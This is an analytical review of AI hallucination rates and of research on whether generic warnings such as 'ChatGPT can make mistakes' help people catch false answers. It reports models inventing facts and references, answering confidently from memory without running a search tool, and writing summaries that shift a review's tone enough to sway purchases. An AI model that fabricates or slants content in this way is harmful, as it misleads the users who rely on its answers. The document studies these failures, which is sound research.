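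Artificial Analysis picks hard questions because easy ones don't distinguish between the leading models. Many of these hard questions probably concern rare facts, where models are weakest. Everyday questions are easier on average, so 12% probably overstates how often Fable 5.2 is wrong in ordinary use.

Rates also change when the assistant can search the web. The AI company Oumi checked Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. They were accurate 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). Google has since replaced both models. Oumi probably used the SimpleQA questions, since there are exactly 4,326 of them. O4-mini got about a fifth of those right. Part of the difference must come from o4-mini being a small model, but search evidently helps a lot.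 At 91% accuracy, about one search in eleven still has an inaccurate summary above the results. The computer scientist David Bader told The Deep View that he worries more about the scale than the rate.

A search helps only if the model runs it and looks for the right thing. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software). A model without that information might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, the blogger shubhamg gave Claude Opus 4.8 a search tool, but in over a third of calls it answered wrongly from memory without using the tool. The newer Opus 5 used the tool when it was allowed to reason at length. This is one person's test, on facts that a model can confuse with better-known ones, so the proportion would be lower for ordinary questions.

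The lowest rates come from tasks in which the user supplies the text. Vectara has models summarize documents and checks the summaries for claims that the documents don't support. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports that the model had that rate on Vectara's leaderboard in October 2025. That result is a year old, and summarizing one document is among the easiest such tasks. Longer assignments give models more chances to fabricate. Artificial Analysis now runs a test of legal work in which a document gets no credit if it contains a single material fabrication, even if it is otherwise perfect.

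Broader definitions of failure produce higher rates. The European Broadcasting Union found that assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics. An assistant can misrepresent a news story without inventing anything, so this figure isn't comparable to Vectara's or Oumi's.

None of these tests counts invented references separately, so a model could do well on all of them and still make up a journal article when a student asks for five sources. The best-known counts of invented references come from court filings. They include only the references that someone caught, so they don't show what percentage of references are false.

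### The 60% figure

A much-repeated figure comes from a University of California San Diego study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), which reports that models "hallucinate on 60.33% of post-knowledge-cutoff questions". The study also covered summaries of product reviews, and Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly applied the figure to that part, stating that the AI hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about the products.

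The researchers collected 2,801 descriptions of political news published after April 2025, produced a negated version of each, and asked models whether each description was true. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives results for three small models whose training data ended between March 2023 and October 2024. Llama 3 8B accepted 75% of the true descriptions, Llama 3.2 3B 35%, and Phi-3-mini 9%. The average is 39.67%, which leaves 60.33%, exactly the published figure. That figure therefore appears to be the share of true descriptions that these models failed to recognize as true, when the news was too recent for any of them to have read it. These errors are wrong judgments about statements the models were given, which is different from inventing an event.

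The age of the news explains little of the result. The same models were also bad at the task on stories from 2016 to 2020, where they failed to recognize about 55% of the true items. Phi-3-mini rejected 98% of the false recent items, but it also rejected 91% of the true ones.

Alessa and colleagues also tried warning the models by telling them where their knowledge ended. The warning made Llama 3 8B doubt more stories but did not make it better at picking out the false ones. It correctly rejected 63% of the false recent stories, up from 42%, but accepted only 50% of the true ones, down from 75%. The share of pairs in which it judged both versions correctly fell from 21% to 18%.

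### Summaries that mislead without a false sentence

One part of the study concerns summaries that mislead by changing the tone of the original. Six models summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 media interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified the tone of each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average across the six models, the tone changed in 26.42% of all summaries and in about 22% of review summaries. Some of these changes are probably classification errors, because GPT-4o-mini matched the customer's star rating on only 92% of a sample of 500 reviews.

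One review of a Samsung tablet praised its price, speed and looks, complained about its storage and battery, and ended with the customer returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept the complaints, the return and some of the praise, but left out the customer's remark that they still enjoyed the tablet most of the time. Everything in the summary has a basis in the review, yet the review was classified as neutral and the summary as negative. A check for unsupported claims, like Vectara's, would presumably not have flagged the summary.

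To test whether such changes affect decisions, the researchers recruited 70 people online. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, participants chose between two manufacturers of the same household product, such as a kettle or a video doorbell. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a model's summary and in 52% after reading the original review. In the paper's abstract, this appears as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

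In their reply to the paper's reviewers, the researchers explain that buyers in the experiment saw summaries in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review positive. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* adds that the team chose examples with extreme changes. For the four models with a published breakdown, only about 4% of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive, and the most frequent change was from positive to neutral. The result shows how strongly an overly positive summary can affect a decision to buy, but not that AI summaries in general make people buy more. The summaries were also shorter and tidier than the reviews, which may account for some of the effect, and nobody spent any money.

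A reviewer of the paper objected that human summarizers also change emphasis, and that the study didn't measure how often they do. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a review should keep the customer's judgment, and that no company could hire people to write summaries on this scale. The reply is reasonable, but the objection still matters to a shopper deciding whether to trust an AI summary less than a human one.

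Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on the product. Drecksler (2026), summarizing a Business Insider article, reports that AI summaries raised people's intention to buy electronics and appliances but made no difference for restaurants and hotels. In a randomized experiment outside shopping, false claims changed opinions no more than a slanted selection of true ones did (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025, *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*). If that holds for assistants, a model that stopped fabricating could still mislead people about as effectively. A 2025 survey cited in *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) found that 58% of US adults refer to AI summaries when they search online, so many people would be exposed to such a model.

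Cautioning the model did little to prevent these changes. When the San Diego team told Llama 3 8B to be an unbiased summarizer and not to alter the tone, the rate of changes rose from 14.5% to 15.2% for reviews and fell from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews. None of the 18 remedies they tried worked across all models and tasks.

### One notice for all of it

ChatGPT displays the same notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes", whether a user pastes in a lease to summarize or asks it to recall the date of an obscure court ruling. It is far more likely to invent the date than to invent something in the summary, though the summary may leave out an important clause. The notice is true, but to be informative it would have to change with the task. For the question about the ruling, it would have to include the fact that many models, when they don't know such a date, give an answer anyway about half the time.

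## The view that warnings help people spot false answers

A general warning can't show readers which answers are false, but on this view it can still help by prompting them to check answers against what they already know. People usually accept what others tell them unless something gives them a reason to doubt it, so a reader who isn't thinking about accuracy may accept a claim that she knows enough to reject. If this is right, warned readers should reject some false answers and still accept most true ones. A warning also costs very little, because a company writes it once and shows it to everybody, so it would be worthwhile even for a gain of a few percentage points that would be a poor return on a training course.

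### A notice modeled on ChatGPT's

The best evidence for this view comes from Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They showed 419 people 18 questions each, with answers that were true, slightly false or grossly false. Participants rated each answer's accuracy on a five-point scale. One group saw a warning modeled on ChatGPT's, and the other saw no warning.

| Kind of answer | Rating without notice | Rating with notice | Detected as false without notice | Detected as false with notice |
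|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Slightly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Grossly false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48.4% | 57.4% |

As the view predicts, ratings of false answers fell, while ratings of true answers hardly moved. The gap between true and grossly false answers widened from 1.42 points to 1.70, and the gap between true and slightly false ones from 0.69 to 0.87. A warning that only made people more suspicious would have lowered ratings of true answers too, so these participants got somewhat better at telling true answers from false ones.

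The effects are small, though. If each person saw six answers of each kind, the notice helped them catch about one more of the twelve false ones. They still missed more than two thirds of the slight errors. Nahar and colleagues put chance at 40%, presumably because two of the five points on the scale count as calling an answer false, so people did worse than chance on slight errors even with the notice. That comparison is a little harsh, because someone clicking at random would also call 40% of the true answers false, and these participants rated slight errors below true answers.

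Slight errors probably matter most in practice, because they are the hardest to see. The match that Copilot invented for West Midlands Police was arguably a slight error, since West Ham did play that day.

Nahar and colleagues also measured whether people would like or share each answer. Participants again favored the truer answers. The notice changed what people said about the answers, but it made no difference to whether they would like or share them.

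### "I'm not sure, but…"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the warnings were part of the AI's answers. The researchers asked 404 people to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, chosen so that most laypeople wouldn't know the answers and a quick search wouldn't settle them. Three of the four groups also saw responses from a fictional "AI system A". The researchers had taken these from Microsoft's Copilot, picking four that were right and four that were wrong, and lightly edited them.

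One group saw responses that expressed no doubt. For the second group, half the responses opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the third, half opened with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no assistant. Everyone could use other sources.

| Group | Same answer as the assistant | Correct overall | Correct when the assistant was right | Correct when the assistant was wrong |
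|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, no expressed doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Assistant, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Assistant, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person doubt lowered agreement by six points and raised accuracy by nine, both statistically significant changes. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects in the same direction, but they were not statistically significant. The last two columns come from an exploratory analysis, one the researchers had not registered in advance. They suggest that the gain in accuracy came almost entirely from the questions the assistant got wrong.

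Kim and colleagues attached the phrases at random, so an answer that began "I'm not sure" was no more likely to be wrong than one that didn't. But participants could check the answers. In the first-person group, 34% said they had searched the internet themselves when the assistant expressed doubt, against 23% when it did not. One of them wrote, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google". A search can separate right answers from wrong ones, which explains how randomly placed doubt can still lead to better decisions. This makes a better argument for warnings than the ratings do. However, the evidence that doubt prompted searches is thinner than the evidence for the gain in accuracy, because it rests on people's own reports and the groups as a whole did not differ significantly in the sources they used.

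The advantage of the first person is also less certain than it looks. When Kim and colleagues compared the two wordings directly, they found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. Agreement was lower for answers that expressed doubt than for plain answers in both groups, but it fell further in the impersonal group (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than in the first-person group (from 79.5% to 73.4%). Perhaps people took "it's not clear" as a remark about the question and "I'm not sure" as a remark about the assistant. Some of the other results fit this reading. On wrong answers that expressed no doubt, the first-person group was right 43.6% of the time. The impersonal group was right 32.8% of the time, almost the same as people who never saw any doubt. Only the first-person group became less willing to use the system. If this reading is correct, a notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes"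 might also have the broader effect, because it is about the assistant, but Kim and colleagues did not test one.

People without an assistant were faster and got the most questions right, mostly because the assistant was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right nine times in ten, they would be correct on 0.9 × 88.5 + 0.1 × 33.0, or about 83% of questions, when it expressed no doubt. They would be correct on about 86% when it expressed first-person doubt, and about 77% with no assistant. People would then do better with the assistant than without it, and the benefit of the warning would shrink from nine points to three because there would be fewer errors to catch.

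### Whether the findings have held up

Both experiments used models that are now several generations old; Kim and colleagues collected Copilot's responses in July 2023. People also know more about fabrication now. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 82% of participants already knew that language models fabricate, and 68% said they had experienced it. Such people learn less from a warning. More than half of those with experience said they recognized fabrications mainly by the poor quality of the content, which suggests that they catch only the crude ones.

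No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated either design with a current model, but several have tested parts of the argument. If a notice works by drawing attention to accuracy, a more noticeable one should work better. Yan and Tan (2026), in *当 AI 事实检查出错时* ("When AI fact-checks go wrong"), tested this with 450 internet users in China. Participants read four health stories and judged whether each was true, then read a fact-check by the Chinese assistant DeepSeek and judged again. Two of the four fact-checks were wrong. Each carried a label, either in gray at the foot of the page or highlighted at the end of the answer. Every label asked readers to check the content carefully, and some also advised them to compare sources and watch for bias and hallucinations.

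After the fact-check, people who saw the highlighted label judged 50.3% of the stories correctly, slightly less than the 52.8% for those who saw the gray one. The fuller wording made no difference to accuracy. When the fact-check was wrong, the share of correct judgments fell from 51.8% to 20.8%, even though everyone saw a label. Because there was no group without one, the experiment can't show that labels are useless, but it is evidence against the idea that bigger, more explicit notices would work well.

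When DeepSeek wrongly rejected a true story, people who had seen the highlighted label rated the story as less accurate than other participants did. The label seems to have made them more cautious about the news but not about the fact-check. Yan and Tan speculate that a prominent label may even make the system look professional and well monitored.

A much longer warning can lower trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, had 500 US adults look at health conversations with a chatbot. Some saw only the standard line that AI can make mistakes. The rest first went through a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the standard line and 2.73 with the cards, and health cards lowered it more than general ones. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding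 when to use an assistant. Participants never had to say whether an answer was true, so the study didn't test whether the cards help people spot false ones.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) also complicates the evidence on doubt expressed within answers. It compares displays of a model's uncertainty at different levels of detail. When the display marked individual words or parts of words, people agreed with the AI more often and were no better at detecting its errors. A display that marked uncertainty about relations led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, the opposite of what Kim's participants reported. They seem to have relied on the display instead of checking for themselves, whereas Kim's argument depends on doubt prompting people to check.

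Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found that a tentative tone made little difference to how 115 people judged medical chatbots, and that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether they would seek a second opinion. This is weak evidence against Kim and colleagues, because Denecke and Gabarron did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently or randomize the scenarios. Their survey is more useful as a measure of how often people miss errors when asked directly about accuracy. Depending on the scenario, between 11% and 36% agreed that inaccurate advice was accurate.

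### From rating answers to using them

Nahar and colleagues asked every participant to rate the accuracy of each of eighteen answers. Because both groups got this request, it can't by itself explain the difference between them. But it may well have affected the size of that difference, because asking people to judge accuracy is itself a kind of warning. In research on news, Pennycook and colleagues found that people who first rated the accuracy of a single unrelated headline were later better at distinguishing true headlines from false ones.

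Rating the answers could have affected the result in either direction. The ratings may have prompted most of the doubt people were capable of, leaving the notice little to add, in which case it would do more for someone who isn't already thinking about accuracy. Or the notice may work only on people who are already judging answers, and then it would do less in ordinary use. The experiment can't show which is right, because nobody in it used an answer without rating it. The results for liking and sharing lean toward the second possibility.

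Research on ordinary conversation also casts doubt on this view. Blanchard and colleagues note that people who are cooperating seldom assess whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to, and that people use assistants to get things done, not to grade them. A warning might make the tenant in the earlier example slightly more likely to doubt her assistant's answer if a researcher asked her to rate it, but in ordinary use nobody asks her to.

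Kim's experiment comes closer to real use, because people had to reach their own answers and could get them wrong. But after each question they had to rate their confidence in the assistant's answer and report what they had based their own answer on, which would strongly remind them that the assistant might be mistaken. Kim and colleagues also discarded 252 of the 656 completed responses under rules meant to remove bots and careless participants. This was sensible, but it left a group more attentive than everyday users of these products.

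A warning has to get people to keep looking after they have an answer, and even these participants mostly did not. Without the assistant, 93% said they had searched the internet, compared with 19% of those whose assistant expressed no doubt. When the assistant expressed doubt in the first person, the figure was 27%, but the difference from 19% was not statistically significant.

General warnings have had mixed results in experiments that measure whether people follow advice. Bo and colleagues found that a disclaimer improved reliance on one task, but in another experiment, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as readily with its usual notice as without it. Warnings therefore seem more likely to help people who are already examining an answer, such as an editor checking a draft line by line, than someone who just wants to know what to tell her landlord.

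## The view that general warnings change little of what people do

People can read a warning, agree with it and still follow the answer above it. Researchers who doubt the value of general warnings therefore focus more on what people decide than on how they rate answers. Their best evidence is a trial that used the wording of ChatGPT's warning, and a recent review of the field reaches a similar conclusion.

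### A trial with medical students

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short case descriptions, each written to include signs of two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one of the two, the researchers showed them feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, explaining why the other was correct. The student could then switch. One group also saw a prominent notice with the feedback, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", and the other group did not.

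Students switched in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 would mean no difference, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 2.59. Given a rate of 15.3% without the notice, the ends of that interval correspond to rates of about 8% and 32% with it. "Warnings fail" is therefore too strong a title, because the result is compatible with a warning that halves the number of switches and with one that doubles it.

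The interval is wide because the 186 students switched fewer than 90 times in 558 decisions. A trial would need nearly 700 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 15% to 10%. This one had about 280 per group, and they were not independent because each student made three.

Kıyak and colleagues think the students already gave ChatGPT so little credit that they were near a "behavioural floor", where further caution has hardly any effect. The students' average weight of advice was 0.15, compared with an average of 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking. Even a warning that stopped all switching could have lowered the switching rate by only about 15 percentage points.

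The weight of advice adds no information beyond the switching rate here. A student with two options either stays, which counts as 0, or switches, which counts as 1, so the average is the share of decisions that were switches. The comparison with 0.30 is also loose, because much of the earlier research presumably used numerical estimates, which, unlike a choice between two diagnoses, can move part of the way toward the advice.

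Reliance may also have been low because these students had committed to a diagnosis before they saw any advice, and people tend to stick with a first answer. Many people ask an assistant because they don't have an answer yet, like the tenant who wanted to know her notice period. If the students relied on the advice so little that a warning could hardly reduce their reliance further, the trial is weak evidence of how warnings affect users who start out relying heavily on an assistant.

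A more serious limitation is that the advice was arguable rather than false. Each case supported both diagnoses, so students made no clear mistake whether they switched or not. The trial therefore measured how willing students were to follow ChatGPT, not whether they relied on it too much. It could not have detected whether a warning helped people reject false answers and keep true ones, the effect Nahar and colleagues reported for their notice.

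Someone who doubts warnings could reply that a student has good reason to let a small nudge decide when a case is evenly balanced. If the notice can't change the decision then, it seems unlikely to do so when a fabricated answer looks clearly right. I see no flaw in this argument, but it is an inference from the trial that the trial did not test.

The notice may have had an effect that the switching rate does not measure. Among the students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who did not see it. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). If the difference is real, the notice made students more likely to argue with the advice without changing how often they took it.

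### Ratings, intentions and instructions

Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *AI talking science*, studied attitudes rather than decisions. In October 2023 they asked 508 adults in Germany to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Participants read a conversation between a user and a fictional chatbot called ChatAI. One group first read a disclaimer about the chatbot's unknown data sources and possible quality problems.

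Everyone then rated the chatbot and its information on seven-point scales. Fourteen items measured trustworthiness, with pairs such as "intelligent" and "unintelligent". Seven measured the credibility of the information, and seven the chatbot's objectivity. The table shows the effects of the disclaimer and of people's existing attitudes toward chatbots, in Cohen's *f*. For two groups of equal size, *f* is half the difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations.

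| Rating | Effect of the disclaimer | Effect of attitude toward chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Credibility | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Objectivity | 0.10 | 0.49 |

The effects on trustworthiness and credibility were not statistically significant. The effect on objectivity was significant but fell below 0.15, the smallest effect Greussing and colleagues had decided in advance to consider meaningful. Their sample gave them a 92% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so their null result is firmer than the medical trial's, although it concerns ratings and not behavior.

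Supporters of warnings would also expect this result. Everything ChatAI said about nanoparticles was correct, and a warning that helps people tell correct information from errors should not change their ratings of correct information. Greussing and colleagues would have needed a second conversation containing errors to distinguish between the two views.

Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55% later failed a question about whether they had been told about ChatAI's data sources. Excluding them did not produce a significant effect, but the remaining sample of about 230 people was too small to rule out a modest one.

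A company that adds detail to its disclaimer to make readers more careful might get the opposite result. *Always Check Important Information!* describes three experiments on scientific texts written by AI. In the third, a basic disclaimer made no difference compared with none, while a disclaimer about AI's limitations and one about its strengths each raised credibility ratings.

Disclaimers also seem to make little difference to what people intend to do, though this evidence is less reliable. Denecke and Gabarron asked people whether they would seek a second opinion after reading each of fifteen medical answers. Between 50% and 89% said yes for the seven answers with a disclaimer, and between 41% and about 88% for the eight without. The ranges overlap almost completely, so the medical problem and the advice itself probably mattered much more than the disclaimer. But the answers differed in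 many other ways, and the disclaimers varied in wording, so these differences could easily hide a small effect.

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) comes closer to providing what the medical trial lacked, because its participants received advice that was clearly right or wrong. Across four experiments, 131 participants sorted abstract shapes or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice from a simulated AI. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 45% for part of that session, then recovered. Some participants were told at the start to remain skeptical and review each piece of advice, while others received neutral information.

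The skeptical instruction helped in one of the four experiments and made no difference in another, while performance tended to be slightly worse with it in the remaining two. Each experiment had only about 33 people, split between two conditions, so these differences could be due to chance and give no good reason to expect either a benefit or a harm. Peters and Scharlau note that their instruction appeared only once, whereas an earlier study found that a disclaimer reduced over-reliance when it stayed on screen throughout. ChatGPT's notice is more like that disclaimer than the one-time instruction.

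Their experiments do show that people's behavior doesn't always follow their attitudes. Participants trusted the AI less after its advice became much worse, and their trust stayed lower after the advice improved. Yet their performance returned to its earlier level, which suggests they were using the advice much as before.

### The review that ranks general warnings weakest

The June 2026 review by Blanchard and colleagues covers 18 studies of people using AI for tasks such as choosing a car, reaching a diagnosis or planning a trip. It is mainly about assistants that an organization provides, such as an airline's chatbot, because customers may reasonably take the assistant's answers as the organization's own. There are few studies of these assistants, so most of the evidence comes from related settings.

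Blanchard and colleagues find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they consider. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. They caught more errors in three kinds of task when researchers described where a system tends to fail. Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. The reasoning is that a source makes an answer easier to check and a description of typical failures helps people decide which answers to check first, while a general warning does neither.

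That reasoning is sound, but the evidence on general warnings is thin, since only three of the 18 studies tested one. One was the medical trial. In another, by Bo and colleagues, 400 people solved logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. A disclaimer reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but it generally did not help people judge when to rely on the AI. The third, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, included a condition with ChatGPT's own notice, but the review cites its result for a different text, which discredited AI as a source. The low ranking of general warnings therefore rests largely on the medical trial, which was inconclusive, and the study by Bo and colleagues, in which the disclaimer partly worked.

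Blanchard and colleagues also leave out Nahar's experiment, the best evidence against this view. This is defensible because Nahar's participants were grading answers, and the review is about people with a task to complete. But the review includes the misinformation study, whose participants read an article and then rated their agreement with a list of statements. Nahar's effects were so small that including them would probably not have moved general warnings far up the ranking, but it would have made the evidence look less uniformly weak.

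The review also cites a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI fabrications by 14 May 2026. Blanchard and colleagues take this as a sign that awareness and general warnings may not be enough when checking is optional or burdensome. The database shows that many lawyers and litigants failed to check, but it can't include those who read a warning, looked up a citation and deleted it before filing, because there is no record of them.

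One of the review's three authors, Laura O'Laughlin, works at Analysis Group, an economic consultancy, and the other two teach at business schools. Such consultancies advise companies in disputes, and the review discusses what companies owe people who receive false answers. This connection may matter to readers, though they can check the ranking against the studies the review cites.

The review's criticism of measurement is more persuasive than its ranking. All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification, two examined skepticism, and none examined both verification and skepticism. Researchers usually design a warning to make people doubt or check, then record only whether they followed the AI's advice. They infer from a drop in reliance that people became more skeptical, and when reliance doesn't drop, they can't tell where the warning failed.

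Suppose a student in the medical trial reads the notice, becomes suspicious and looks up both diagnoses in a textbook. She finds ChatGPT's choice as defensible as her own and switches to it. The trial would count her as taking the advice, just like a student who switched without checking, even though the notice had worked as intended for her. Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording what people do along the way, such as whether they open a source or revise an answer.

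Asking people whether a warning influenced them is a poor substitute for measuring what they do. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people read short advisory texts and rate, from 1 to 5, how much "the disclaimer" had influenced their opinion. The highest average was 3.40, for texts with a bold disclaimer at the end, but texts with no disclaimer averaged 3.12. Each person read about ten texts, so some may have been thinking of an earlier disclaimer. Others may have assumed there was one. The survey is too small to show much about disclaimers, but without the ratings for texts that had none, 3.40 would have looked like a moderate influence.

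### What a null result leaves open

Supporters of general warnings can reply that a small trial without a significant result does not show that warnings do nothing. They can also repeat their argument that warnings cost little, so even a very weak effect might be worth having. Suppose an assistant gives a million wrong answers a day and people act on 15% of them. A notice that lowered this to 14% would prevent 10,000 bad decisions a day. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, a trial would need about 19,500 decisions in each group, roughly seventy times as many as the medical trial had.

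The first half of this reply is plainly right, but the second is weaker than it looks, because the notice could increase reliance as well as reduce it. The medical trial's results are compatible with a larger increase, in percentage points, than decrease, and the higher credibility ratings in *Always Check Important Information!* suggest that an increase should be taken seriously. The calculation also changes if the notice discourages people from relying on correct answers, which usually far outnumber wrong ones.

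The argument from cost also does not extend to warnings long enough to have a clearer effect. The cards that Zhou and colleagues used, which lowered trust, each held people for five seconds, then asked how important the risk was and whether they already knew about it. Participants then had to write a short reflection. Few companies would put customers through this sequence before every conversation. Compared with people who saw only the standard line, those who saw the cards became less inclined to prefer an assistant over an ordinary web search for medical questions and for help in living with an impairment. Their preferences for emotional companionship did not change significantly. These results come from ratings of comfort rather than records of use.

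The two sides are also partly answering different questions. A company can justify keeping a warning in small type if it expects even a slight benefit, and the present evidence doesn't rule one out. A hospital or police force would need a much larger effect to treat that warning as enough protection. Even at the most favorable end of the medical trial's interval, students who saw the notice would still have switched about half as often as those who didn't.

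## Why people read past warnings

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people read past warnings. They have tested some of these with AI assistants but borrowed others from work on computer security, lie detection and persuasion, and the borrowed ones may not apply to AI assistants. Each reason calls for a different remedy. Redesigning a warning could help people who no longer notice it, but it won't do much for people who have read it and decided that checking isn't worth their time.

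### Notices that people no longer see

*Habituation* means ceasing to notice a message after seeing it many times. This seems likely to happen with ChatGPT's notice, which appears in the same words and the same place in every conversation. The idea comes mostly from research on security warnings, such as those a browser shows before it opens a suspicious site. People look at these warnings less closely the more often they see them, even though the warnings, unlike ChatGPT's line of small type, usually interrupt what the user is doing.

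This explanation is plausible for AI assistants but hard to test. Researchers would have to follow the same people through weeks of ordinary use to see whether the notice had less effect over time. None of the experiments on notices described so far ran that long.

Two studies suggest that habituation is not the only reason people read past warnings. Greussing and colleagues invented both their chatbot and its disclaimer, so nobody had seen either before, yet many participants apparently didn't take in the disclaimer. Yan and Tan's highlighted label should have looked new even to regular users of DeepSeek, but it didn't help people judge health stories. Habituation could more easily explain the result of the trial with medical students, because its notice used ChatGPT's own wording, which the students had presumably seen many times.

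A related problem is that a notice depends on people remembering to stay alert, as Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2025) point out in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. Someone may read the notice carefully at nine and not be thinking of it when an invented date appears at eleven. A brighter color wouldn't solve this, because the reminder would have to appear with the invented date, which a general warning can't do.

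### Believing a cooperative partner

Research on lie detection has found that people seldom question a cooperative partner's statements unprompted. This default works well between people because most statements are honest, and a listener who questioned every one could hardly hold a conversation. Listeners become suspicious when a claim sounds implausible or the speaker has an obvious motive to lie. A fabricated answer from an AI assistant usually sounds plausible, and the assistant has no obvious motive to lie.

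The research behind this explanation is about people talking to people. Blanchard and colleagues apply it to AI assistants, but say it is still an open question how readily customers accept unchecked answers from a company's assistant, and why. They also mention "cognitive surrender", a proposal that regular users may rely on the system to monitor their thinking for them. They cite a survey of knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own ability at the task reported more. That fits the proposal, but the survey can't show which came first, and people who dislike checking may simply be happier with the tools.

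Advertising may strengthen the default. The company that posts the warning also promotes the assistant, and Blanchard and colleagues argue that promoting a tool as reliable or already vetted invites people to treat its answers as checked. Such promotion may work best on people who know least about the technology. Consumer research cited in their paper found that people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI because they were more likely to see it as magical. Those studies did not measure whether people followed wrong answers.

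Even people who want to be careful have little basis for judging an assistant's answers. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new kind of problem. Someone who works with a colleague for months, for instance, learns that she is excellent on tax law but vague about dates. An assistant's weak spots are harder to learn because they depend on things like how often a fact appeared in its training text.

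### Fluent wording taken as a sign of accuracy

Another proposal is that readers take good writing as evidence that the writer knows the subject. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* uses the word "epistemia" for the resulting mistake of accepting plausible language in place of truth. The habit has some basis with human writers, since anyone who could write a clear summary of a research paper had usually read it. Illingworth writes that the summary wrongly crediting him with a finding about memory had the confident tone of an abstract. It also gave the wrong year for his paper, and the prose showed no sign of either error.

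Much of the experimental support predates AI assistants. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Reber and Schwarz, who found that people were more likely to judge a statement true when its color made it easy to read. They also cite Fazio and colleagues, who showed in 2015 that repeating a false statement made it seem truer even to people who knew the correct fact. Colored print and repetition differ from good prose, but all three make a statement easier to take in, and researchers suspect that people mistake this ease for truth. The 2015 result also suggests that knowing a subject only partly protects people from this mistake.

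The evidence from AI assistants is less direct. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a study in which several participants considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". In another study it cites, people found information more credible in a conversation than as static text, and were worse at spotting inaccuracies in the conversation. This suggests that the conversational format affects credibility, perhaps in a different way from fluent wording.

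In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about its opponents. Blanchard and colleagues see this as direct evidence for the role of fluency, but the personal information may matter more than GPT-4's style. Salvi and colleagues also introduced no errors for people to catch, so the experiment can't show that fluent wording hides false statements.

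### Warmth and politeness

Many assistants are friendly as well as fluent. Yazan and colleagues tested whether friendliness affects how much people rely on an assistant when they can easily look things up. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, and each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones. A button opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

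Roughly half the participants had a neutral chatbot, and the rest had a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to "dive in" further. The researchers made the warm answers by rewriting the neutral ones, so the facts were the same.

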